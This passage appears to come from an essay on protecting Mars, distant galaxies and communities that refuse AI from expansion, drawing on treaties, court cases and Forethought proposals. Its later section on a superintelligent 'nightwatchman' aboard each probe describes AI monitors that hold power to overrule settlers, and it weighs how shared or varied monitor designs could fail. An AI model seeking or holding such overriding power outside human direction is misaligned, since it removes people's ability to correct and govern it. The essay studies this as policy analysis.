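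Real people influence one another, so their answers are not independent, and a good negotiator would change the plan until more of them agreed. Giving vetoes to groups instead of individuals would also make agreement easier. Three delegations might well reach a deal that eight billion people could not. But if one of the three represents people who reject every alteration of space, it would veto any plan that involves one, so improving the plan would not help and reducing the number of vetoes would hardly matter.

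Unanimity also fails to spare everyone from being overruled, though that protection is what makes it attractive. Rae (1975), a political scientist, argues that neither unanimity nor a universal right of consent is possible. If Mars stays empty because one person objected, everyone who wanted to live there has to put up with a result they never accepted. Buchanan and Tullock concede part of this, noting that full protection from other people would require unanimity for private decisions as well as public ones.

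### Why irreversible choices are different

Objectors have a better argument for a temporary veto than for a permanent one.

1. We do not yet know whether it would be right to transform Mars.
2. If we wait, people can still transform it later.
3. If we transform it, nobody can restore it later.
4. People will probably know more in the future.
5. Therefore we should wait, unless waiting would cost more than we can expect to gain from deciding better.

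Suppose transforming Mars would be worth 100 points if it is right and −100 if it is wrong, with equal chances, while leaving it alone is worth nothing. If we decide today, either choice is worth zero on average. If a century of study would reveal the answer but subtract 5 points, waiting is worth 45 on average, because we would go ahead only if transforming Mars was right. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open its option value.

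The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. If the study taught us nothing, we would have lost 5 points. But people do sometimes change their minds about what a place is for. *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, gives the example of Antarctica, which people once expected to mine and divide into territories but later preferred to keep for wildlife and research.

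This argument depends on uncertainty, so it cannot support a ban that stays in place no matter what people learn. Cosmic preservers who are certain that altering Mars is wrong can use the argument to gain time, but they have to accept that the answer may go against them. The second premise is also not strictly true of the whole cosmos, because some galaxies move out of reach during the wait.

### What a delay costs

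Bostrom's higher estimate is that each second of delay in settling space loses 10²⁹ potential lives. He still concludes that a utilitarian should accept a delay of more than ten million years if it reduces the risk of never settling space by one percentage point, because galaxies last for billions of years. If a settled supercluster would flourish for one billion years, a ten-million-year delay loses 1 per cent of that time, which is no worse than a 1 per cent chance of losing all of it. By the same reasoning, a thousand-year pause would be justified if it lowered the risk by one in a million.

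In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) similarly argues that losing galaxies is no reason for haste, because what matters is the share we lose. The part of the universe we could affect shrinks by about one part in five billion a year, or roughly three galaxies out of 20 billion. The table combines this rate and Ord's longer-term figures with Bostrom's estimate of lives.

| Length of delay | Potential lives lost | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
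|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 10³⁸ | 1 in 50 million |
| 1,000 years | 10³⁹ | 1 in 5 million |
| 1 million years | 10⁴² | 0.02% |
| 100 million years | 10⁴⁴ | 2% |

The last column assumes that the standard model of cosmic expansion is right.

A totalist should worry much more about the dangers people face while they wait than about the galaxies they lose by waiting. If a civilisation confined to Earth has a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying itself each year, it has a chance of almost 10 per cent of doing so within 1,000 years. That is about half a million times the share of galaxies it would lose by waiting that long. Bostrom's argument therefore supports a pause that makes people safer, but counts heavily against one that leaves them exposed. Allowing a few self-sufficient refuges during the pause would address some of this worry, though they would alter the places where people built them.

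People who care mainly about those already alive have more reason to hurry than totalists do. Bostrom points out that, on a person-affecting view, the people who exist now have to survive long enough to benefit from humanity reaching the stars. A ban on settling space need not delay medicine, so it need not shorten anyone's life. But if the ban lasted a century, someone who dreams of living on Mars would never get to, unless medicine kept them alive until it ended.

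### The long reflection

Ord calls a pause of this kind the long reflection. *The Precipice* describes it as a stage that begins only after humanity has made itself safe from extinction and similar catastrophes. People would then take their time deciding what future they want before committing to it. MacAskill similarly calls for centuries of reflection before humanity settles the stars.

*For A Deep Reflection* (2026), an essay on the blog Bentham's Bulldog, defends the idea with a historical comparison. If people had settled the galaxy a few hundred years ago, they might have taken slavery with them, and settlers today might take factory farming. It would be surprising if ours were the first society without a serious moral blind spot. The essay also gives people who favor expansion a reason of their own to wait. On critical-level views, a new life makes the world better only if its wellbeing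 is above some threshold, and makes it worse if its wellbeing is below it. Suppose the threshold is 2 and settlers create a billion people whose wellbeing is 1. A totalist would count this as a gain of a billion, while a critical-level theorist would count it as a loss of a billion. Someone unsure which theory is right could therefore use ten trillion stars to make things worse.

According to the essay, Ord never meant that everyone should stop work for 1,000 years to think, and advanced AI might do more thinking in a few years than humans could in those 1,000. That would make the pause short enough for most expanders to tolerate. A reader commenting on the essay objects that long chains of reasoning go wrong unless people test them against experience. If each step is 95 per cent reliable, a 20-step argument is sound only 36 per cent of the time. The reader concludes that people should reflect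 while they expand. This is a good point about how to live on other worlds, which nobody can learn without trying, but it is less convincing about whether to leave Mars alone, because a trial there would already disturb the planet. A trial on one unremarkable moon might be a reasonable compromise.

### Would a pause be illiberal?

Goldstein and Salib object that a long reflection sounds liberal but might require illiberal policies, including limits on ordinary growth. An economy growing at only 3 per cent a year becomes more than 360 times larger in 200 years. A society that wanted to reflect for that long before allowing such a change would have to prevent this growth, and perhaps ban space settlement and AI development. They also doubt that handing the reflection to a superintelligent AI would help. Requiring people to obey its conclusions would be illiberal, but an AI that could only make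 proposals might not convince anyone of its stranger ideas. They add that liberal societies have already been reflecting on their values for centuries.

The objection is strong against a pause on all major change, but much weaker against a ban on launches to other stars. Even if people already used all the sunlight that falls on Earth, about one two-billionth of the Sun's output, their energy use could grow by 3 per cent a year for about 720 years, or by 30 per cent a year for about 80 years, before they needed another star. Such a ban would leave nearly every galaxy alone for now without restricting ordinary growth. However, it would not protect Mars, which growth within the Solar System might well consume.

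Objectors can also reply that expansion is imposed on people who never agreed to it. *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis* warns that a single interstellar mission could begin an irreversible wave of settlement, and that independent civilisations might then endanger everyone. One of its examples is vacuum decay, a hypothetical event in which an extremely energetic experiment creates a bubble that spreads at the speed of light and changes the laws of physics inside it. If each of 100 billion settled star systems had a one-in-a-trillion chance per century of causing such a disaster, the chance of at least one would be about 10 per cent in the first century and 63 per cent over 1,000 years.

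Nobody knows whether disasters of this kind are possible. The essay's figure for the chance that they are real and could destroy a galactic civilisation is a hunch that varies from day to day, between 20 and 70 per cent. But the reply doesn't need a high probability. A liberal who accepts state licensing of nuclear power stations can hardly call launching a self-replicating probe a private matter. Goldstein and Salib accept that governments should correct harms to third parties, so they could support licensing interstellar launches without supporting a general pause. Objectors would then get a hearing on safety, but not on whether lifeless worlds have value.

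### Bans that expire

MacAskill prefers narrower and temporary restrictions. *How to Make the Future Better* (Forethought, 2025) suggests several for space. Governments could require international approval before anyone claims resources there, or allow travel beyond the Solar System only for science. They could also agree now on rules that take effect later, for example when the space economy reaches 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. That trigger would leave some time to negotiate, but not much. If the space economy then grew by 30 per cent a year and Earth's stood still, the two would be equal in about 18 years. MacAskill warns that he has not examined these ideas deeply and that some may prove harmful.

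He would also have major new laws lapse unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson proposed a limit of 19 years for every law and constitution, because "the earth belongs always to the living generation". A more recent example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. It began under interim agreements, which helped to persuade countries other than the United States to join. Negotiations for permanent agreements started after five years and took another four. Expanders might likewise accept a 20-year ban on settling Mars even if they would fight a permanent one.

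The rule for ending a waiting period matters more than its length. Suppose the invented population has banned all settlement beyond Earth. If the ban needs a majority to renew it, it lapses at the first vote, because 85 people in 100 prefer settling space to leaving it alone, provided Earth is safe. If the ban continues until 90 per cent vote to lift it, it never ends unless some cosmic preservers change their minds. A ban on dismantling Earth could also lapse if it needed a majority to renew it, since 55 people would rather convert everything. Expiry dates therefore suit bans that protect uninhabited places better than bans that protect people's homes. Jefferson's principle supports the same conclusion, because a law that protects Earth binds later generations only until they repeal it, while a decision to dismantle Earth would bind them forever.

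### How treaties have restrained people

The best precedent for binding restraint is the ban on mining in Antarctica, which followed the veto of a weaker agreement. In 1988, after six years of negotiation, governments concluded a convention to regulate mining there. It could take effect only if every country that claimed Antarctic territory joined, and by 1989 it was clear that some would not. In 1991, governments instead adopted the *Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty*. Under Article 7, "any activity relating to mineral resources, other than scientific research, shall be prohibited".

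The Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol* makes clear that the ban on Antarctic mining has no time limit, though people often suppose it runs out in 2048. According to the explanatory notes to Britain's *Antarctic Act 2013* (2013), any change needs the agreement of all the Consultative Parties, the countries with a vote under the treaty, only until 2048. After that, governments still cannot lift the ban unless a binding set of rules for mining is in force. *Introducing the Protocol*, a guide by the campaign coalition ASOC, adds that any amendment after a review would have to meet strict requirements.

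The same need for agreement has worked against conservation in the sea around Antarctica. The international commission that manages fishing there decides important questions by consensus. It has now gone ten years in a row without creating a new reserve, although many members strongly support protecting the waters off the western Antarctic Peninsula (Heath, 2026, *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica*). Governments also left the latest meeting without revised fishing rules, while pressure grew to catch more krill, the small crustaceans that whales and penguins eat (Heilprin, 2026, *Antarctic protection talks fail for 10th year amid krill fishing dispute*).

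Antarctic rules require unanimity both to allow mining on land and to create a reserve at sea. Unanimity protects whatever is already happening, so home preservers and cosmic preservers should want it only where the default is that nobody may touch the place. They would need to secure that default before companies have mines to defend. The Antarctic mining ban has also faced little pressure so far, because digging through the ice would cost more than most minerals are worth. An AI that made mining cheap, there or on Mars, would put such a ban under much more pressure.

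Space law is weaker. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which all the major space powers have joined, forbids countries from claiming the Moon or other celestial bodies as territory and from putting nuclear weapons in orbit. No country has since claimed the Moon. But the treaty leaves everyone free to explore and use space, and MacAskill notes that it is unclear which private uses of space resources would violate it. The United States takes a permissive view of private mining. Cosmic preservers could use the treaty to dispute a company's claim to own Mars, but would struggle to use it to stop the company from operating there.

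The Moon Agreement of 1979 goes further by declaring the Moon and its resources the common heritage of mankind and calling for an international system to govern mining once it is about to become feasible. Fewer than 20 countries belong to the agreement, and the United States, Russia and China are not among them. A treaty does not bind countries that stay out, and the countries best able to mine the Moon have the most to lose by joining. Governments accepted the Outer Space Treaty partly because they gave up little by doing so. An AI that expects expansion to become profitable therefore has a reason to seek commitments while countries would still give up little by making them.

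### Refusing the AI itself

Some people are trying to make refusal binding earlier, by blocking advanced AI. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. According to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (*Reason*, 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause the development of advanced AI. It has not become law. In November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to stop further development of the most advanced models. The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices, according to *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, 2026).

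The lawsuit is closer to a veto than the bill, which needs majorities in Congress. It could let a handful of organisations stop five companies, but they would first have to convince a court that the companies are breaking the law. Neither attempt is about Mars, but either could prevent companies from building an AI capable of dismantling a planet. If one succeeded and developers in other countries also stopped, cosmic preservers would get a longer wait than they are likely to win by bargaining.

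## Making protections last

A ban or a reserve has to outlast the people who agreed to it. This is difficult when the group it protects stays as it is while everyone around it grows richer and better armed. Outsiders may become too powerful to resist, members may sell what the rule protects, small exceptions may add up, or a later majority may repeal the rule.

### When everyone else grows

A modest difference in growth rates soon becomes a large difference in power. *Introducing Plan A*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of two countries whose economies grow by 150 and 100 per cent a year. If they start out equal, the faster-growing one is nine times as large after ten years and could easily crush its rival.

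People who refuse to grow at all fall behind much faster. Suppose the home preservers own 30 per cent of the world economy, matching their share of the population, and keep their output constant while everyone else's doubles every year. After ten years they own about 0.04 per cent. They are no poorer, but they have lost any protection that rested on their relative wealth, their soldiers or their importance as trading partners. Space could make the gap permanent. Forethought warned in *How to Make the Future Better* that a country or company could turn a temporary technological lead into lasting superiority by claiming unowned resources in the solar system.

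The preservers could grow to defend themselves, but this can destroy what they want to preserve, as it would if a community filled its valley with arms factories. An early sign of trouble is that members adopt technology they dislike because they are afraid of falling behind. Another is that the group's share of the world's energy and computing power shrinks while its safety still depends on its own strength.

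Part of the remedy is to set the budget for guarding a reserve as a fixed percentage of the world economy. If the economy doubles every year, a budget fixed in absolute terms falls to a thousandth of its original share within ten years. The preservers also need someone else to enforce the protections. In the plan Alexander describes, fully aligned AIs eventually take over what he calls the "sovereignty layer" of government. Humans still make policy, but the AIs control the nuclear missiles and refuse to fire them for someone attempting a coup. Such AIs could also stop a mining company from seizing a reserve. The preservers would then no longer need to be strong, but they would depend on whoever can change the AIs' instructions.

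### Buying people out

Outsiders may not need force to take over a community's land. Suppose 100 households each own a plot in an unspoiled valley. Each household values its plot at 100 units while nobody has sold, and at one unit less for every neighbour who has sold to a mining company. The company can buy the first plot for slightly more than 100, the second for slightly more than 99, and so on down to 1. It gets the whole valley for a little over 5,050 units, although the households together valued it at 10,000 when it was unspoiled. Every sale is voluntary, but no seller has to consider the harm to the remaining neighbours.

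Owning the valley together does not protect it if a bare majority can sell it. The company could offer 51 households 101 units each and the other 49 nothing, for a total of 5,151. Requiring nearly everyone's consent would make the purchase much more expensive. Forbidding sales altogether would be safest, but a family that wanted to leave would get nothing. A common fund that buys out departing families at a fair price would let them go without giving the company their land. Residents should worry when one buyer acquires plots under several names, or when most of the sellers are in debt.

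### Exceptions and repeals

Erosion is harder to notice because each exception is small and often has a good reason. In 1913, the US Congress let San Francisco dam the Hetch Hetchy valley, inside Yosemite National Park, to supply the city with water. If officials release 1 per cent of what is left of a reserve every year, 37 per cent remains after a century and less than 1 per cent after 500 years. The warning sign is that officials compare the reserve's size with last year's instead of the original. A designer could cap the total that exceptions may ever release, so that each one leaves less for the next.

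A later majority can also end a protection all at once. New York began requiring vaccinations for schoolchildren in 1860, and in 1966 it exempted children whose parents had religious objections. According to *Miller v. McDonald* (2026), a decision by the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit, use of the exemption in private and religious schools rose from 0.54 to 1.53 per cent shortly before its repeal. The worst American measles outbreak in over 25 years followed, with New York at its centre. In June 2019, after the exemption had lasted 53 years, legislators repealed it by 84 votes to 61 in one chamber and 36 to 26 in the other. It had become more vulnerable as more people used it.

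Three Amish schools were fined a total of $118,000 for continuing to admit unvaccinated children. The schools and several Amish parents challenged the vaccine mandate, which has no religious exemption, and lost. In December 2025 the Supreme Court told the Second Circuit to reconsider. According to *Vaccines, Religious Liberty, and the GVR As Doctrinal Signal*, the Supreme Court had never before set aside a ruling that upheld such a mandate. But the Second Circuit reached the same result in June 2026, holding that a law that applies to everyone and shows no hostility to religion needs only a rational connection to a legitimate goal.

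Mill would have accepted the legislators' reason, because measles spreads to other people. Leaving a planet untouched poses no such risk, so the case for repealing its protection would be weaker. A village that refuses AI should still worry about the court's test. A law requiring every district to host robot factories would show no hostility to the village, but it would end the village's way of life. An exemption is secure only if it overrides general laws as well as hostile ones.

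### A plan to preserve 99 per cent of the world

*AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, offers home preservers more than most of the bargains discussed so far. The project calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, delaying superintelligence until 2040. Even so, the economy roughly doubles every year, as Rodriguez and Cox note in a summary.

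In the scenario, the world has three kinds of territory by 2036. Robots run enormous mines and factories in industrial zones. New housing is in arcologies, which are skyscraper complexes surrounded by nature. Historic and nature preserves cover the other 99 per cent, and Paris and Yosemite look much as they did in 2025. The scenario protects Earth by moving most industry into space, so it does nothing for people who want to preserve the cosmos.

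One per cent of Earth's land is about 1.5 million square kilometres, roughly the area of Mongolia. If the developed area started at that size and doubled every year along with the economy, it would cover all the land in less than seven years. The preserves therefore depend on a firm limit on development, or on industry leaving Earth on schedule.

*The Conservation Ethic in AI 2040*, an essay on a discussion forum, asks who chose these preserves and who looks after them. Nature reserves now cover only about 18 per cent of the area in question, and some of them may contain industry. If people drift away to the arcologies, roofs will collapse and Yosemite will lose the people who maintain its paths and monitor its wildlife. Abandonment might produce a wilderness, but it would not preserve Paris. If someone plans the preserves instead, they will have to decide whose neighbourhood becomes a factory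 and what happens to residents who refuse to move. These choices could be left to a market, but the essay predicts that the richest communities would then preserve themselves and impose their own view of history on the landscape.

One reader replies that AI could do the maintenance, and that industry would need at most 1 per cent of the planet's surface, so land would not be scarce. This is a fairly good answer about labour but less convincing about knowledge, because much of what people know about caring for particular places exists in no database, and some communities would not want to share it. Another reader suggests that inhabited places already resemble preserves because zoning laws limit building there. Residents could then stay, but their protection would be a planning law that a later majority could repeal.

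The scenario does reduce the pressure to sell. Alexander reports that everyone receives a share of the new wealth, worth $25,000 a year in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035. Few people with that income would have to sell their homes to pay a debt.

### Would tradable galaxies be fair?

The scenario's epilogue gives people private claims to distant resources in space, which they can sell. If eight billion people divided Ord's 20 billion reachable galaxies equally, each would get two and a half. Critics expect the rich to buy most of these claims. After the Soviet Union collapsed, ordinary Russians received vouchers for shares in state companies. Many sold them cheaply, and a few people ended up controlling the companies.

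Defenders can reply that sellers get something they want more than a galaxy, and that even the poorest people in this future would be rich by present standards. The critics answer that energy may extend life as well as provide luxuries, so someone with 1,000 galaxies might live 1,000 times as long as someone with one. Equal shares do not fix inequality if people can sell them immediately, because those who are already rich would soon buy them up. A ban on sales would prevent this, but it would also stop home preservers from trading galaxies they don't want for a secure Earth. The scenario's supplement on space suggests the less drastic remedy of distributing a tenth of the resources now, another tenth in a century and another in a millennium. People who sold their first share for too little could then learn from the mistake.

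Tradable claims would let cosmic preservers buy galaxies to leave them empty, perhaps at low prices from people who have no use for them. But an empty galaxy earns its owners nothing, while the owners of settled galaxies grow richer and can offer each new generation of preservers more to sell. A galaxy bought for preservation will probably end up with someone who wants to develop it unless its use is permanently restricted.

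### A monitor on every probe

Such a restriction also needs enforcement at a great distance. If settlers broke a promise in the Andromeda galaxy, people on Earth would find out only millions of years later, and a response would take at least as long to arrive. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes preventing violations on the spot instead:

1. Every probe that leaves the solar system carries a superintelligent AI, the "nightwatchman".
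2. The nightwatchman keeps enough power in the new colony to overrule anyone there.
3. It checks how settlers use industry and computers, and stops them from doing anything on a short list of prohibited things.
4. It lets no further probe leave without a copy of itself.

The list would cover taking other people's property, endangering the universe and creating astronomical amounts of suffering. Settlers would otherwise govern themselves. The monitors could also enforce contracts between galaxies, which would allow moral trades between people who could never check on each other.

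A reserve would benefit only if it counted as someone's property or appeared on the list. But because the monitors control the places that probes leave from, an untouched galaxy would need no guards of its own, which suits cosmic preservers.

Forethought adds that the monitors have to travel with the first probe capable of starting a race for resources, because monitors sent later might never catch up. Expanders would therefore have to wait until people had agreed on the rules. The most distant colonies would eventually stop receiving updates, so any mistake in their rules could become permanent.

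Monitoring would restrict freedom considerably. A monitor might have to watch every large industrial facility in its star system, and settlers who left Earth to escape government would be governed by the monitor on their ship. A shared flaw could also leave every reserve unprotected at once. Suppose each monitor design has a 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw. If all colonies use the same design, there is a 1 per cent chance that protection fails everywhere. If they use 100 independent designs, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one is flawed, but each flaw affects only the colonies with that design. Using varied designs is therefore better for protecting reserves, where a local failure destroys only part of what people want to keep, but worse for preventing a disaster that a single colony could spread to everyone.

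Forethought would probably oppose the whole scheme without strong guarantees that the monitors would enforce only the narrow list, which nobody can give today. Preservers who want a monitor to protect their galaxy should also consider what else a majority might add to its list.

### The right to leave

Protections that keep outsiders away from a community can also stop its members from leaving. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), the political theorist Chandran Kukathas argues that a free society should tolerate communities that are not liberal, as long as their members are free to leave. He would not let the state reform such communities, partly because he thinks a central authority with that much power is more dangerous than many small, intolerant groups.

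Susan Moller Okin, a feminist political philosopher, took the opposite view in *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1999). She argued that many groups that seek special rights control women's lives, and that the leaders who speak for them are often older men. In later work she argued that a girl with little schooling and an early marriage may have no realistic way to leave the group, even if the law allows it.

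Advanced AI strengthens both arguments. An AI able to supervise every household would be the kind of authority Kukathas feared. But it could also offer a home, an income and protection from reprisals to anyone who leaves, without interfering in how those who stay live. That would make leaving much more realistic for adults. It would do less for a girl who has grown up believing that everyone outside is wicked, so Okin's objection still supports giving children some independent knowledge of the world.

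If people have a real right to leave, nobody can promise that the group will survive. If couples have two children on average and a fifth of each generation leaves, the group shrinks to about a tenth of its original size after ten generations. The AI should protect people's freedom to live in the village rather than try to maintain its population.

### Children and medicine

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972) deals with the conflict between a community and its children. Wisconsin required children to attend school until age 16. Three Amish parents withdrew theirs at 14 and 15, after the eighth grade, because they believed high school would draw the children away from their faith. A county court fined them $5 each. The Supreme Court sided with the parents, noting that the Amish had supported themselves for more than 200 years in America and gave teenagers practical training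 at home.

Wisconsin argued that Amish children who later left the community would be unprepared for life outside. The U.S. Supreme Court called this "highly speculative" and expected their skills and work habits to find a ready market. In a separate opinion, Justice White pointed out that many did leave (Morgan, 1986, *Wisconsin v. Yoder 406 U.S. 205 (1972)*). Justice Douglas, dissenting in part, wrote that children have "constitutionally protectible interests" of their own (quoted in Foster, 2009, *Wisconsin v. Yoder (1972)*). The majority did not decide what should happen if a child wanted to attend school and the parents refused. Its deference to the community is close to Kukathas's view, while Douglas's concern for the individual child is closer to Okin's.

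Two parts of the ruling would work badly for a village that refuses AI. First, it protects only religious objections. The justices said that Thoreau, who withdrew to Walden Pond for philosophical reasons, would not have qualified. Mill's argument for leaving people alone doesn't depend on religion, so an AI that follows it should treat religious and philosophical objectors alike. Second, the justices assumed that people who leave can find work. If AIs do most jobs, neither farming skills nor two more years of school will help them much. They will need an income and someone to explain how the outside world works. The Amish already baptise people only in late adolescence, when they choose whether to accept the church's rules. A village could similarly let its young people spend time outside, without losing their place at home, before they decide whether to stay.

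Medicine justifies firmer limits. Adults can refuse treatment for themselves, but even *Yoder* allows the state to limit parents' power when their decisions endanger a child's health or safety. The Second Circuit distinguished vaccination from schooling because a vaccine requirement does not tell children what to believe. That distinction is less clear if the doctor is an AI, because the child then meets what the village rejects. Human nurses could deliver AI-designed drugs instead. Urgency also matters. A child with meningitis needs help immediately, while a drug that slows ageing can probably wait until the patient is old enough to accept or refuse it.

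### People who do not know what they are refusing

Villagers who reject AI know roughly what it is, but the few peoples who avoid nearly all contact with the rest of the world may not. India forbids outsiders to approach North Sentinel Island, whose inhabitants have driven visitors away with arrows. Since 1987, Brazil has generally avoided first contact with isolated peoples in the Amazon and tried to keep outsiders off their land. A major reason is that common infections have killed large numbers of people soon after contact.

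The anthropologists Robert Walker and Kim Hill argued in *Science* in 2015 that governments should instead organise careful contact with medical support, since loggers and miners were likely to reach these groups anyway. Survival International, which campaigns for indigenous peoples, objected that contact has repeatedly been deadly and that the decision belongs to the people themselves.

If an isolated group shoots arrows at outsiders, that is good evidence that its members do not want visitors, but poor evidence that they would refuse antibiotics, which they may never have heard of. Nobody can ask for their informed consent without first making the contact they may not want. An AI might make contact medically safe, for instance by sending a messenger that carries no germs. This would remove the strongest argument for isolation, but not the problem of consent. Contact could permanently end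 the group's way of life. Waiting lets the group choose later, but any child who dies of a curable disease in the meantime loses that choice.

The most defensible policy is probably to leave these peoples alone, protect enough land for them to live on, and be ready to help if they approach. But this is uncertain, and better medicine would strengthen the case for contact. In the meantime, an AI should not treat their silence as consent to changes that would affect them even without contact, such as a Dyson swarm that dims the Sun.

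If the founders of a village that refuses AI also banned news from outside, their great-grandchildren might not know that AI was an option. The village should therefore be exempt only if some source of outside information stays open from the beginning.

### Questions for an outsider

Someone who wants to know whether a protection is real could ask:

1. Who would stop a violation, and could they still do so if everyone else became a thousand times richer?
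2. Can one member, or a bare majority, sell what the rule protects?
3. How much has the place lost since the rule began, and is there a limit on the total?
4. What would it take to repeal the rule, and can an ordinary law override it?
5. Who drew the boundary, who pays for upkeep, and may the residents stay?
6. Could a 16-year-old girl with no money leave, and would she know that she could?
7. When did the rule last stop something that powerful people wanted to do?
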